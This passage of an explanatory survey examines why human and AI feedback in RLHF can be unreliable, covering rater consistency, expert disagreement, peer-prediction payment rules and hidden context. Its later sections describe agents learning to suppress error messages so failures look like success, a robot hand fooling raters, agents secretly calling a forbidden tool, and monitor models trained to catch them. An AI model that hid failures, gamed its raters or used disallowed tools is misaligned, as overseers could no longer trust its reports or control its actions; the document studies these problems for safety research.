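The full Dawid-Skene model allows for different kinds of error, such as a rater who seldom rejects a right answer but often accepts a wrong one. A program first treats the majority verdicts as provisionally correct and estimates each rater's error rates against them. It then uses those rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be right, giving more weight to the better raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

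All of this assumes that the raters' errors are independent given the correct answer to each item. Suppose two raters always choose the longer of two answers, which is right 60% of the time, while a third reads carefully and is right 80% of the time. The first two agree on every item, and each agrees with the careful rater on 56%. The formula then gives the first two an accuracy of 100% and the careful rater an accuracy of 56%. For the panel that shares 20% of its errors, the formula puts each rater's accuracy at 90% instead of 70%.

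Statisticians have extended the model to allow for difficult items and for groups of similar raters. These versions still need an assumption about which errors raters share, and the ratings alone can't fully confirm it.

### Whether raters stand by their own choices

A developer can also check whether raters agree with themselves. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) did this with an experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for another. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the other face. They missed 87% of the swaps.

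Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences. After some choices, participants saw a new page with one answer, labeled as the one they had selected, and were asked why they had chosen it. In four of each person's 20 trials, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants reported 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One person had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, that person praised it as "specific and accurate".

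The remaining 91% includes swaps that people noticed but did not mention. Language models classified the written explanations, and counted a swap as detected only if the participant said the answer shown was not the one they had picked. Nine participants did not object to any of their four swaps but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of the other explanations fitted the original choice better than the answer shown.

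The study shows that raters can give fluent reasons for preferences they never expressed, so collecting reasons along with choices would not reliably reveal how a rater decided. It does not show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after the choice, and an ordinary rating platform would have stored the original choice correctly. Another result is more informative about the labels themselves: the participants' choices matched those already in the dataset only 56.1% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so kappa is about 0.12.

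The problem is different when language models replace human raters. Wu falsely told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine of them almost always corrected the mistake, since their earlier reply was still in the conversation. But when told instead that the other answer was much better and asked to reconsider, models usually gave in, at a median rate of 91.4% across the 13 models that Wu tested cleanly.

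Wu tested whether a developer would notice bad labels by training reward models on HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in up to half of them. Developers commonly test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the answer that raters preferred. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels, the accuracy of the smaller of two models fell by only 0.9 percentage points, yet the model picked a different winner in about 11% of test pairs. These figures imply that the model switched away from the raters' choice in about 6% of pairs and towards it in about 5%, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

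Wu puts more weight on the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. The gap halved for the smaller model when about 16% of labels were wrong, and for the larger one at 33%. Part of this shrinkage should occur even if the model fits the labels correctly. If raters prefer an answer 90% of the time, swapping a tenth of the labels at random lowers that rate to 82%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap then falls from 2.2 to 1.5, but the same answer still wins. The halving is therefore weaker evidence of damage than the changed winners.

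In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched existing data for raters who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person gave scores at least 15 points apart, on a 100-point scale, to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. One person greeted a model with "Hello" on three occasions and scored the same friendly reply 10, 50 and 100. However, PRISM participants score several models' answers side by side, so the score for a greeting may depend partly on the other answers shown.

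They also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to have the same meaning, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The researchers also report that 35.7% of ratings on similar PluriHarms prompts were inconsistent, but this overstates the problem because it includes four pairs in which they thought one prompt was more harmful than the other.

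Raters who were more consistent than the median gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than the rest. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The labels in a safety dataset can therefore depend heavily on which raters the developer keeps.

The remaining raters may still be wrong. Someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. Anyone whose ratings are near the top of the scale also has less room to vary, which could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Small panels often split almost evenly, so removing raters for any reason would change some majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model. They also point out that consistency checks don't detect when a rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative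 and someone else takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

Checking a rater's consistency can therefore reveal errors, but it can't show that the ratings are correct. If an item has one correct score, a rater who gives it 10 and then 100 must have been wrong at least once, but one who gives it 100 twice may have been wrong both times.

### Disagreement among experts

Better qualified raters do not necessarily agree more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first practised using the scales together for 90 minutes. Each then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, such as correctness, empathy and likelihood of harm, without knowing which model had written it.

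The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. The rest comes from differences between raters and from noise. For a single psychiatrist, the value ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the criterion, and anything below 0.40 is poor by a common guideline. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the range to 0.22 to 0.56.

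Agreement was lowest on boundaries, or how clearly an answer states the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Of the 170 answers that Rater A scored 4, Rater C scored 163 as 2. In an interview, Rater C said an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested seeing a professional.

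These two psychiatrists read the same words and applied different rules. A developer who chose either rule could check each answer against it by reading the answer. If the developer averages the scores instead, a 4 and a 2 become a 3, which fits neither rule.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement in their study reflects coherent clinical philosophies and not measurement error. This is convincing for boundaries, because Rater C's scores closely match Rater C's explanation. The evidence for other criteria comes more from interviews held after the scoring, which may not be reliable, since Wu's participants gave plausible reasons for choices they had not made. With only three psychiatrists, it's also hard to tell a school of thought from one person's habits. The correlations may be low partly because the answers were similar in quality, since the average deviation among the three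 scores was only about half a point.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, with an average deviation of 0.60, and least about answers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), with an average of 0.46. Even if they had agreed, that would not have shown that they judged the dangerous cases correctly. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance.

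### Paying raters to agree

Raters sometimes disagree because they don't put in the effort. Reading an answer carefully takes time, and a developer who can't check the verdicts may pay just as much for guesses. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed to address this by comparing each rater's reports with those of other raters, without relying on known correct answers.

The simplest rule pays a rater for each verdict that matches a peer's. As Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, explain, this encourages people to report the more common verdict too often. If 90% of answers are good, a rater who finds a bad one may still earn more by calling it good. An improved rule subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway:

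pay = agreement on the same item − agreement across different items

To calculate the second term, the developer compares one rater's verdict on an item with a peer's verdict on a different item. Suppose half of the answers are good and half are bad, and both raters behave in the same way:

| What both raters do | Same item | Different items | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully, with 80% accuracy | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
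| Always say "good" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Say "good" if the answer is longer than average | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Read carefully, with 100% accuracy | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The fourth row assumes that half of the answers are longer than average. The rule removes the reward for always saying "good" and for guessing. But raters who look only at length earn nearly three times as much as honest raters with 80% accuracy, and as much as raters who never make a mistake. If length is unrelated to quality, a single honest rater among colleagues who follow length would match them on half of the items and earn nothing.

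Raters can end up in this position without conspiring, because length is easy to see and anyone who expects others to favour long answers has a reason to do the same. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, study this problem among students who grade each other's essays. A student can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance, but judging its argument takes work.

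Some payment formulas use only the raters' reports, without prior knowledge of how the raters' observations are distributed. Gao and colleagues prove that no such formula can guarantee that honest, careful reporting always pays everyone at least as well as any other stable pattern of behaviour. When raters grade essays, for example, their reports may follow the essays' quality or their length, and without that prior knowledge nothing in the reports identifies which pattern the teacher wants. Experiments with people have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite several in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they settled on uninformative answers.

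Earlier peer prediction rules generally ensured that honesty gave the highest average score when everyone else was honest. That may not be enough if an employer pays a bonus only above some cutoff, because a dishonest strategy with a lower average score can be more likely to reach a high cutoff. Zhang and colleagues recently designed rules under which an honest rater with honest peers is at least as likely to reach any cutoff as a dishonest one.

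One of their rules, enforced agreement, fixes in advance how often each verdict should appear. If the quota is 50 "good" verdicts in 100 and a rater gives 70, a program changes 20 of the "good" verdicts to "bad" at random before comparing the rater's verdicts with a peer's. Reporting the common verdict too often then brings no benefit. The guarantee about cutoffs holds only when there are two possible verdicts, and it assumes that peers are honest. If all raters called only the longer half of the answers good, they would meet the quota exactly and agree on every item.

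*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to rankings by paying raters according to how many pairs of items they place in the same order as a randomly chosen peer. Honest ranking is the best strategy if the peer is honest and each rater receives independent evidence that is more likely to match the true order than to reverse it. Raters who share a liking for long answers don't have independent evidence. The paper's strongest guarantee also assumes that raters don't use strategies based on the items' labels, such as ranking answers in the order they appear on the screen.

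In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply peer prediction to language models instead of human raters. A model's answer earns a high score if it helps a separate model, the expert, predict other models' answers. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then used these scores to train it to be truthful. The second stage recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters.

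The basic theorem assumes that all the models share the same prior expectations about each other's answers. A second theorem relaxes this assumption for large and varied groups of models. Both theorems concern honest reporting, and an honest answer can still be wrong. If most of the models had learned the same falsehood from similar training data, an answer that repeated it would also help to predict the other models' answers.

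### Checking a few items against the truth

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler payment rule for cases where someone trustworthy can judge a few items. In a large class, teaching assistants might grade a random sample of the essays. If an assistant has graded an essay, the teacher pays the student grader for matching that grade, and otherwise pays a fixed amount. Students don't know which essays the assistants will grade, so they have a reason to read all of them. Paid raters can be checked in a similar way with gold items, which have known answers and look like ordinary work.

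Gao and colleagues show that using peer prediction for the essays that no assistant grades requires more checks by assistants than the simple scheme, which ignores the other students' grades. This holds for all the peer prediction rules they knew of that could be used in this way.

The earlier example shows why. Suppose an honest rater is 80% accurate, the trusted judge is always right, and careful reading takes effort that the rater values at 0.03 per item. On a checked item, the same formula pays the honest rater 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on average, and a rater who follows length earns 0. With fixed pay for unchecked items, honesty is worthwhile if the developer checks more than 10% of items, because 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, the value of the effort. With peer prediction on the unchecked items, a rater whose colleagues all follow length can earn 0.5 on each of those items by doing the same. The developer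 would then have to check about 66% of items to make honest reading the better choice.

With fixed pay, a rater also doesn't have to guess what the others will do. If checks are frequent enough, careful and honest work pays best whatever they report. Wright, Leyton-Brown and a co-worker had earlier studied a peer grading system of this kind over three years of a large class and found that it worked well in practice.

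The trusted judge in this scheme may make mistakes, but the mistakes must not favour any particular kind of answer. If the teaching assistants also prefer long essays, students who grade by length will match them more often than chance and earn part of the reward meant for reading the essays.

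## Facts the rater cannot see

Careful, honest raters can all agree and still be wrong because none of them can see a relevant fact. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. One person taught a robot to do a backflip with about 900 choices in less than an hour. But according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People who watched the clips gave it credit for a grasp.

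The raters saw a flat image, which contained too little information about depth to show whether the robot hand was holding the object or hovering in front of it. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easier to judge. The judgement was verifiable even before this change, because the simulator stored the position of every object, but the raters did not have that information.

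Hidden context is information that affects which verdict is right but that the rater lacks when judging. It is common in ordinary use of AI. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to an assistant's summary of ten web pages has usually not read the pages. Raters also lack context when they judge answers about a story without the full text, or judge advice before anyone knows its consequences.

### What training maximises

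Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built a mathematical model of this situation. It has four parts:

- **States.** A state is everything that is true of the environment at one moment, such as which programs are installed and which commands have failed. A run of the policy is a sequence of states. Its return, *G*, is the total value of those states by the rater's own standards.
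- **Observations.** The rater sees only part of each state, such as the lines in a log file. Different runs can produce the same observations.
- **Belief.** After seeing the observations *o*, the rater gives a probability *B*(*s* | *o*) to each run *s* that could lie behind them.
- **Choice.** The rater compares runs by the return they expect, given that belief, and picks between them according to the Bradley-Terry formula.

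The value that the rater sees in a run *s* with observations *o* is therefore an average over all the runs that might have produced those observations:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')$$

Suppose a clip shows the robot's hand in front of a ball. A grasp is worth 10 points and hovering is worth nothing. If the rater thinks a grasp is 80% likely, the clip looks worth 8 points to them, whether or not the hand is holding the ball.

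Ordinary RLHF treats the ratings as if the rater had seen everything. The Bradley-Terry formula turns choice probabilities into differences between scores, which here are differences in $G_{\text{obs}}$. If comparisons are unlimited and each state always produces the same observation, the reward model learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant. The policy then maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over its runs, although the developer wanted it to maximise $J$, the average of $G$. Direct preference optimisation leads to the same result.

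In the model, the rater has consistent values and weighs the possibilities correctly according to their belief. Lang and colleagues accept that real people do neither reliably, and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. They also note that the problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, because $J_{\text{obs}}$ would then equal $J$. The rater would know how often this particular robot only hovers, so mistakes about single clips would cancel out on average. Real raters don't have this knowledge, and the policy keeps changing during training.

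### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater can value a run too highly or not highly enough. Lang and colleagues measure these mistakes separately:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G) \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

$E^+$ is the overestimation error and $E^-$ is the underestimation error. Averaging each error over a policy's runs makes it possible to compare that policy with another, usually the truly best one.

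A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another if it has a higher average overestimation error and also looks better to the rater. The robot hand is an example. Lang and colleagues borrow a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, so "deceptive" does not imply intention here.

A policy shows overjustification relative to another if it has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower true value. It gives the rater a more accurate picture but sacrifices too much true value to do so. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who has one hour a week with a supervisor. The student could report last week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the full hour on it to make a good impression, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

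The main theorem in "When Your AIs Deceive You" assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Suppose training yields a policy that looks best to the rater but is not truly best, while a truly best policy does not look best to the rater. Then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the truly best one.

The proof is short. For any run, $E^+ - E^-$ equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$, because one of the two errors is always zero. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

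$$\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^- = J_{\text{obs}} - J$$

The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so its right-hand side is larger. Its left-hand side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. Deceptive inflation is more overestimation in a policy that looks better, and overjustification is less underestimation in a policy that is truly worse.

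*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. If the trained policy is truly 5 points worse than the best one, the ratings must overstate its quality by at least 5 points more than they overstate the best policy's.

The theorem does not predict how often training ends in such a policy. Hidden facts do no harm if the policy that looks best is also the best, even if raters overrate it. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a policy that fully maximises its reward. In practice, developers have limited data and penalise the policy for moving far from its starting point, so a trick that the starting model almost never uses may not become common. The theorem shows the direction in which training pushes the policy, but estimating the size of the effect requires examples or experiments.

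### When hiding an error pays

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The rater sees only a log. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try to install it with error messages suppressed. Successful installations appear in the log either way. But if an installation with suppressed errors fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers.

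| What happens after the drivers are installed | True return |
|---|---|
| The agent stops | 1 |
| CUDA installs successfully | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the log shows it | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the log does not show it | −4 − *r* |

The number *r* measures how much the rater minds a hidden failure, beyond the failure itself. Let *h* be the rater's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the drivers. Such a log looks worth

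$$(1 - h) \times 1 + h \times (-4 - r) = 1 - h(5 + r)$$

Suppressing errors makes a difference only if the installation fails. An open failure then earns −4, and a hidden one earns $1 - h(5 + r)$. Hiding therefore pays as long as

$$h < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

If *r* is 1, hiding a failure is advantageous unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals one. This threshold falls to 50% if *r* is 5 and to 20% if *r* is 20. It is high for small *r* because a silent log can also have an innocent explanation, which the rater much prefers to a visible failure.

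Suppose CUDA installs successfully half of the time, *r* is 1 and the rater's suspicion is 50%. The average returns are:

| Choice | True value | Value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 |

Normal logging is the best policy, but training selects the one that suppresses errors. At 90% suspicion, suppressing errors would appear to be worth only 3.3, and training would select normal logging. Lang and colleagues also ran the training with a simulated rater, varying *h* and *r*, and the policy switched exactly where the formula predicts.

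More suspicion does not always help. If CUDA installs only 10% of the time, the best choice is to stop, which is worth 1, while trying with normal logging is worth −2.5. But to a rater with 90% suspicion, stopping looks worth −4.4, because the rater takes the silent log for a hidden failure. Training then selects the attempt with normal logging. The result is overjustification, in which the agent tries an installation that will probably fail and whose only benefit is to show that the agent isn't hiding anything.

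At 50% suspicion, the agent would again suppress errors. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads training to teach the agent to stop. An attempt with suppressed errors produces a better log than stopping if it succeeds and the same log if it fails, so training always favors it over stopping.

All these results rest on the assumption that the rater's suspicion is fixed. A rater who knew that the agent always suppresses errors would read every log without errors as a failure, so the agent would gain nothing by suppressing them. Raters who discover the suppression partway through training might correct some of the damage, but they would first need evidence of it, which the log does not contain.

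### Logs that nobody wanted

A rater can also miss good work because the log doesn't show it. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a mathematics library. By default, the NumPy installer reports only errors, so a successful installation leaves no trace in the log. The agent can turn on detailed logging to prove that the installation worked, but this produces a long log that the rater doesn't want to see.

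A quiet success is worth 5 points more than stopping after Python, a success with a long log is worth 5 − *r* points more, and a failure is worth 1 point less. Suppose installation works half the time and *r* is 1. The rater's trust is the probability they assign to a quiet success when the log mentions only Python.

| Choice | True value | Appears at 90% trust | Appears at 10% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
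| Install quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with a long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Stop after Python | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

When a trusting rater gives the agent credit for work it never did, the agent learns to stop doing the work, whereas a distrustful rater teaches it to produce long logs. With these numbers, the agent switches between the two behaviors at 30% trust.

Quiet installation is actually the best option, but the rater never ranks it first, whatever their level of trust. Stopping always looks better because it produces the same silent log without the risk of a visible failure. Changing the rater's attitude can't fix this, but a log line confirming "NumPy installed" would.

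The simulated training mostly confirmed the predicted threshold, but in four settings the policy kept producing long logs where the theory predicted it would stop.

These examples are deliberately small, but language models have behaved in similar ways. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites an experiment in which a language model altered a file without the simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator concluded that the model had completed a checklist. The paper also cites an experiment in which a simulated overseer could not tell whether an agent had reached a diamond (good) or a ghost (bad), and the agent learned to approach the ghost.

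### What no number of ratings can settle

Perhaps the developer could do better by accounting for what the rater can't see. Suppose the developer knows the rater's beliefs exactly and tries to infer the rater's values from the ratings.

If two outcomes, X and Y, look identical to a rater, and the rater thinks each is equally likely given what they see, their rating reflects the average of the two outcomes' values.

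| True value of X | True value of Y | Value the rater sees |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −10 | 10 | 0 |

The ratings are the same in all three cases, so a million more would give a more precise average but would not show which case is correct. A developer who assumed the values in the top row would train the policy to choose X. If the bottom row were correct, each choice of X would be worth 20 points less than choosing Y.

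Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even with unlimited comparisons and a perfectly known belief, the ratings determine the returns only up to a constant and a set of possible changes that they call the ambiguity. A change *G′* to the returns belongs to this set if it meets two conditions. It must leave the rater's expected return the same for every observation,

$$\sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G'(s) = 0 \quad \text{for every } o$$

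and it must be possible to produce it by changing the rewards of individual states. The ratings settle the returns, apart from the constant, only when no change except zero meets both conditions.

The condition about individual states matters because the same state can occur in several runs. In the NumPy example, the rater sees the same silent log whether the agent stops or quietly succeeds. But the states that occur when the agent stops also occur in other runs that the rater can identify. The ratings of those runs determine the value of stopping, and the value of a quiet success can then be calculated. If the rater's trust is 50% and the silent log rates 2.5 points above the value of stopping, a quiet success must be worth 5 points more than stopping. Both values are therefore unambiguous, although ordinary RLHF fails badly on this example.

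The problem is worse in the CUDA example, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. No other run passes through either of these two success states, so the ratings determine only an average of their values. The ratings are consistent with the rater's real preferences, but also with an enormous preference for successes achieved with errors suppressed. A policy trained on the second interpretation would keep hiding its failures.

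Raters cannot always avoid the problem by choosing their ratings more cleverly. Lang and colleagues give an example in which no set of ratings makes an agent prefer the best action. The agent can take action A, B or C. C is best, and its result usually looks the same as B's, but it occasionally produces A's result by accident. If the raters favour the appearance that B and C share, the agent takes B, which produces it every time. If they favour A's appearance, the agent takes A.

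### Modelling what the rater believes

Lang and colleagues tested whether knowing the rater's beliefs helps in practice. They took four settings of the two installation examples in which ordinary RLHF had chosen the wrong policy. They then refitted the rewards with a program that used the simulated rater's exact beliefs to search for rewards that would explain the rater's choices.

| Example | Chance of success | Rater's belief | Ordinary RLHF | With the belief modelled |
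|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% suspicion | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% suspicion | Makes a needless attempt | Stops (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% trust | Stops | Installs quietly (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% trust | Writes long logs | Installs quietly (best) |

The new method found the best policy in three of the four settings. The theory explains the two NumPy results, because that example has no ambiguity. It does not explain the success with CUDA, where ambiguity remained, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. The experiment also used exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of possible runs, without the noise of real ratings. It shows that the calculation can work, but not that it would work with people.

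The larger difficulty is assuming that the developer knows the rater's belief. Even in the CUDA example, that belief is a table of probabilities over eight possible runs. A real computer has far too many possible states for anyone to hold, let alone write down, a probability for each sequence of them. Beliefs also differ between raters. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about the rater's belief cause only small mistakes in the inferred returns, but this holds only when there is no ambiguity. They also show that when ambiguity remains, a developer who models the belief correctly can still get a worse policy than ordinary RLHF would produce.

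Lang and Forré try to make the assumption more realistic. They suppose that people think in terms of features of a run, such as "the hand is holding the ball", and believe each feature to be present to some degree. The value that the rater sees is then

$$\sum_{\text{features}} (\text{how strongly the rater believes the feature is present}) \times (\text{how much the rater likes it})$$

and the true value uses how strongly the feature is actually present. Suppose a rater gives a clip of the robot hand 10 points. Ordinary RLHF gives those 10 points to whatever the robot did, which was to hover. A developer who knows that the rater believed in a grasp can conclude that the rater values grasping at 10 points, and that hovering has earned nothing.

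Ratings can be ambiguous here too. If raters believe that the hand is holding the ball and moving gently in every clip, their ratings show only the combined value of the two features. A clip in which they see a rough grasp would make it possible to separate the two values. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs across all observations are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

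A developer doesn't know the rater's features either, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement to a broader model that can represent every set of values and ratings the true model allows. If this broader model leaves no ambiguity, the developer can use it in place of the true one. Lang and Forré suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model, assuming that a simple linear translation connects these with the features people use. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this proposal in an experiment. Li, Liu and colleagues object that the whole approach requires someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, and so doesn't extend to open-ended tasks in ordinary language.

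### The diamond in the vault

A developer could also leave the rater's beliefs alone and try to get the missing facts from the AI system. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge: How to tell if your eyes deceive you*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a thought experiment in which an AI system operates the defences of a vault that holds a diamond, and people watch through cameras. A system predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. In one possible future, the diamond stays in the vault. In another, someone tampers with the cameras so that the diamond only appears to be there, or replaces it with a fake. The predicted footage is the same, so a rater who watches it will approve of both futures.

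The system may still distinguish the two futures internally, because predicting the cameras' pictures requires computing what happens to the cameras. The problem is getting it to report this information. People could train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" on cases where they know the answer, but two ways of answering would do equally well in that training. The system could report what its own calculations imply about the diamond, or what a person watching the footage would conclude. These answers differ only when the footage misleads people, and in those cases nobody can supply a reliable training label.

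As with the ratings of X and Y, the available data fit more than one explanation, and the explanations differ in important ways. In both cases, more data of the same kind does not resolve the ambiguity.

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited the public to suggest solutions, limited the goal to straightforward questions with unambiguous answers that the model knows. For every training method they had thought of, ARC's researchers could still describe a case in which the model would give clearly bad answers. They called the problem unsolved "in the worst case" and said such cases might never occur in practice. Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2024.

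A worst-case standard is demanding, since a method could fail in an imagined case and still work on the systems people build. But a developer relying on such a method can't easily tell whether it is working, because the failures would occur where people can't check the answers. EleutherAI, another research group working on the problem, notes on its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* page that the most common way to find out what a model has learned is some version of asking it.

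### Giving raters more information

The simplest remedy for cases like the robot hand is to show raters more, and a small addition is often enough. In the CUDA example, the rater needs only the command that the agent ran. If the command suppresses errors and the log shows no success, the installation failed. A developer can easily record commands with a separate program that the agent doesn't control.

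This works when someone already knows which fact is missing. OpenAI's researchers added the white lines after they noticed the trick. A developer who doesn't know what to add could show raters the complete record, but the record of a long task may run to thousands of lines. A rater who skims it may miss the important line, and then the fact still won't affect the rating.

Li, Liu and colleagues give the full record to a second AI model instead. In one experiment, agents built on small language models (4 to 8 billion parameters) answered questions by searching for information. They could also call a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. When the reward depended only on the final answer, their use of the forbidden tool rose to almost 100% during training. The researchers then added a monitor model, which read the whole record and had to cite evidence for any accusation, and a third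 model, which checked that evidence. The agent lost reward for each confirmed accusation.

When the monitor received no further training, the agents still used the tool in 25% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. When the monitor trained alongside the agent, tool use fell to zero, and the agents answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without it. This result is encouraging for misconduct that leaves a clear trace in the record, such as a call to a forbidden tool, but it doesn't help with the vault, where the record itself may be false.

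Raters could also ask the agent questions, such as "Did you try to install CUDA?", and an honest answer would settle the CUDA example. But the answer is another output, and the rater's reaction to it becomes part of the reward. An agent that gains from suppressing an error message gains in the same way from answering "no". Lang and colleagues leave this out of their model, which assumes that the agent can affect what the rater sees only by changing the environment, not by describing it. As an example of what the model omits, they describe an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing. Questions are useful when the rater can check the reply, for example by asking where the installed files are and looking there.

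The remaining option is to pay for full information on some of the items. An engineer could log in to the computer and see what is installed, or a guard could open the vault. Lang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Mallen and Belrose on how to divide a budget between a few expensive, high-quality judgements and many cheap ones.

A few such judgements can resolve an ambiguity that would remain after any number of ordinary ratings. In the example of X and Y, the ordinary ratings show that the two values average 0. If a rater learns which outcome is which and values X at 10, then Y must be worth −10. The developer still has to know that the rater originally thought X and Y equally likely, but no longer has to guess which row of the table is correct.

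Occasional full information is less effective at removing the incentive to hide. Return to the CUDA example with *r* at 1 and suspicion at 50%. A hidden failure looks worth −2 to an ordinary rater and −5 to one who knows the truth, while an open failure is worth −4. Suppose the training reward is simply the average of all the ratings. If informed raters judge a share *f* of the runs, a hidden failure earns

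$$-2(1 - f) - 5f = -2 - 3f$$

which is below −4 only if *f* is more than two thirds. Few developers could afford that. They can reduce the share by punishing hidden failures more heavily than the raters' own values suggest. If each one that an informed rater discovers costs the agent 50 extra points, checking just under 4% of runs is enough.

The developer should choose at random which runs to check, or at least include some that don't look suspicious, because a well-hidden failure looks like ordinary work.

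### Facts about the raters that the algorithm lacks

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use "hidden context" in another sense, to mean information that the learning algorithm lacks. Lang and colleagues explain that this can include who the raters are, so the paper complements their own study of what raters don't know.

Suppose doctors and patients compare two answers about a drug's side effects. The doctors prefer a short technical answer, and the patients prefer a longer one in plain language. If 60% of the raters are doctors and the training data doesn't record which group each rater belongs to, the reward model learns only that the short answer wins 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gives the short answer a lead of 0.41 points. The lead would be the same if every rater slightly preferred the short answer and chose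 it 60% of the time.

The raters in this example have all the relevant facts about both answers, and each choice is right for the person who made it. Yet a policy trained on their scores will give patients the answer that suits doctors. Recording each rater's profession would help, whereas showing the raters more information would not. The same problem arises with the psychiatrists who applied different rules about how chatbots should state their limits.

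Both kinds of hidden context can occur in the same dataset. If some raters run a program before judging it and others only read the code, they may disagree because they have different facts. A developer who doesn't record who ran the program could easily mistake this for a difference in taste and average the informed verdicts with the uninformed ones.

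## Consequences that come after the rating

A rater may know every relevant fact about the present and still have to guess what an answer will lead to. A rater gives a foresight rating before an output's consequences are known and a hindsight rating afterwards. For example, someone who asks an assistant for a recipe can rate it before cooking or after eating. Most ratings in RLHF are foresight ratings, because raters judge an answer as soon as they have read it.

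### How raised expectations earn reward

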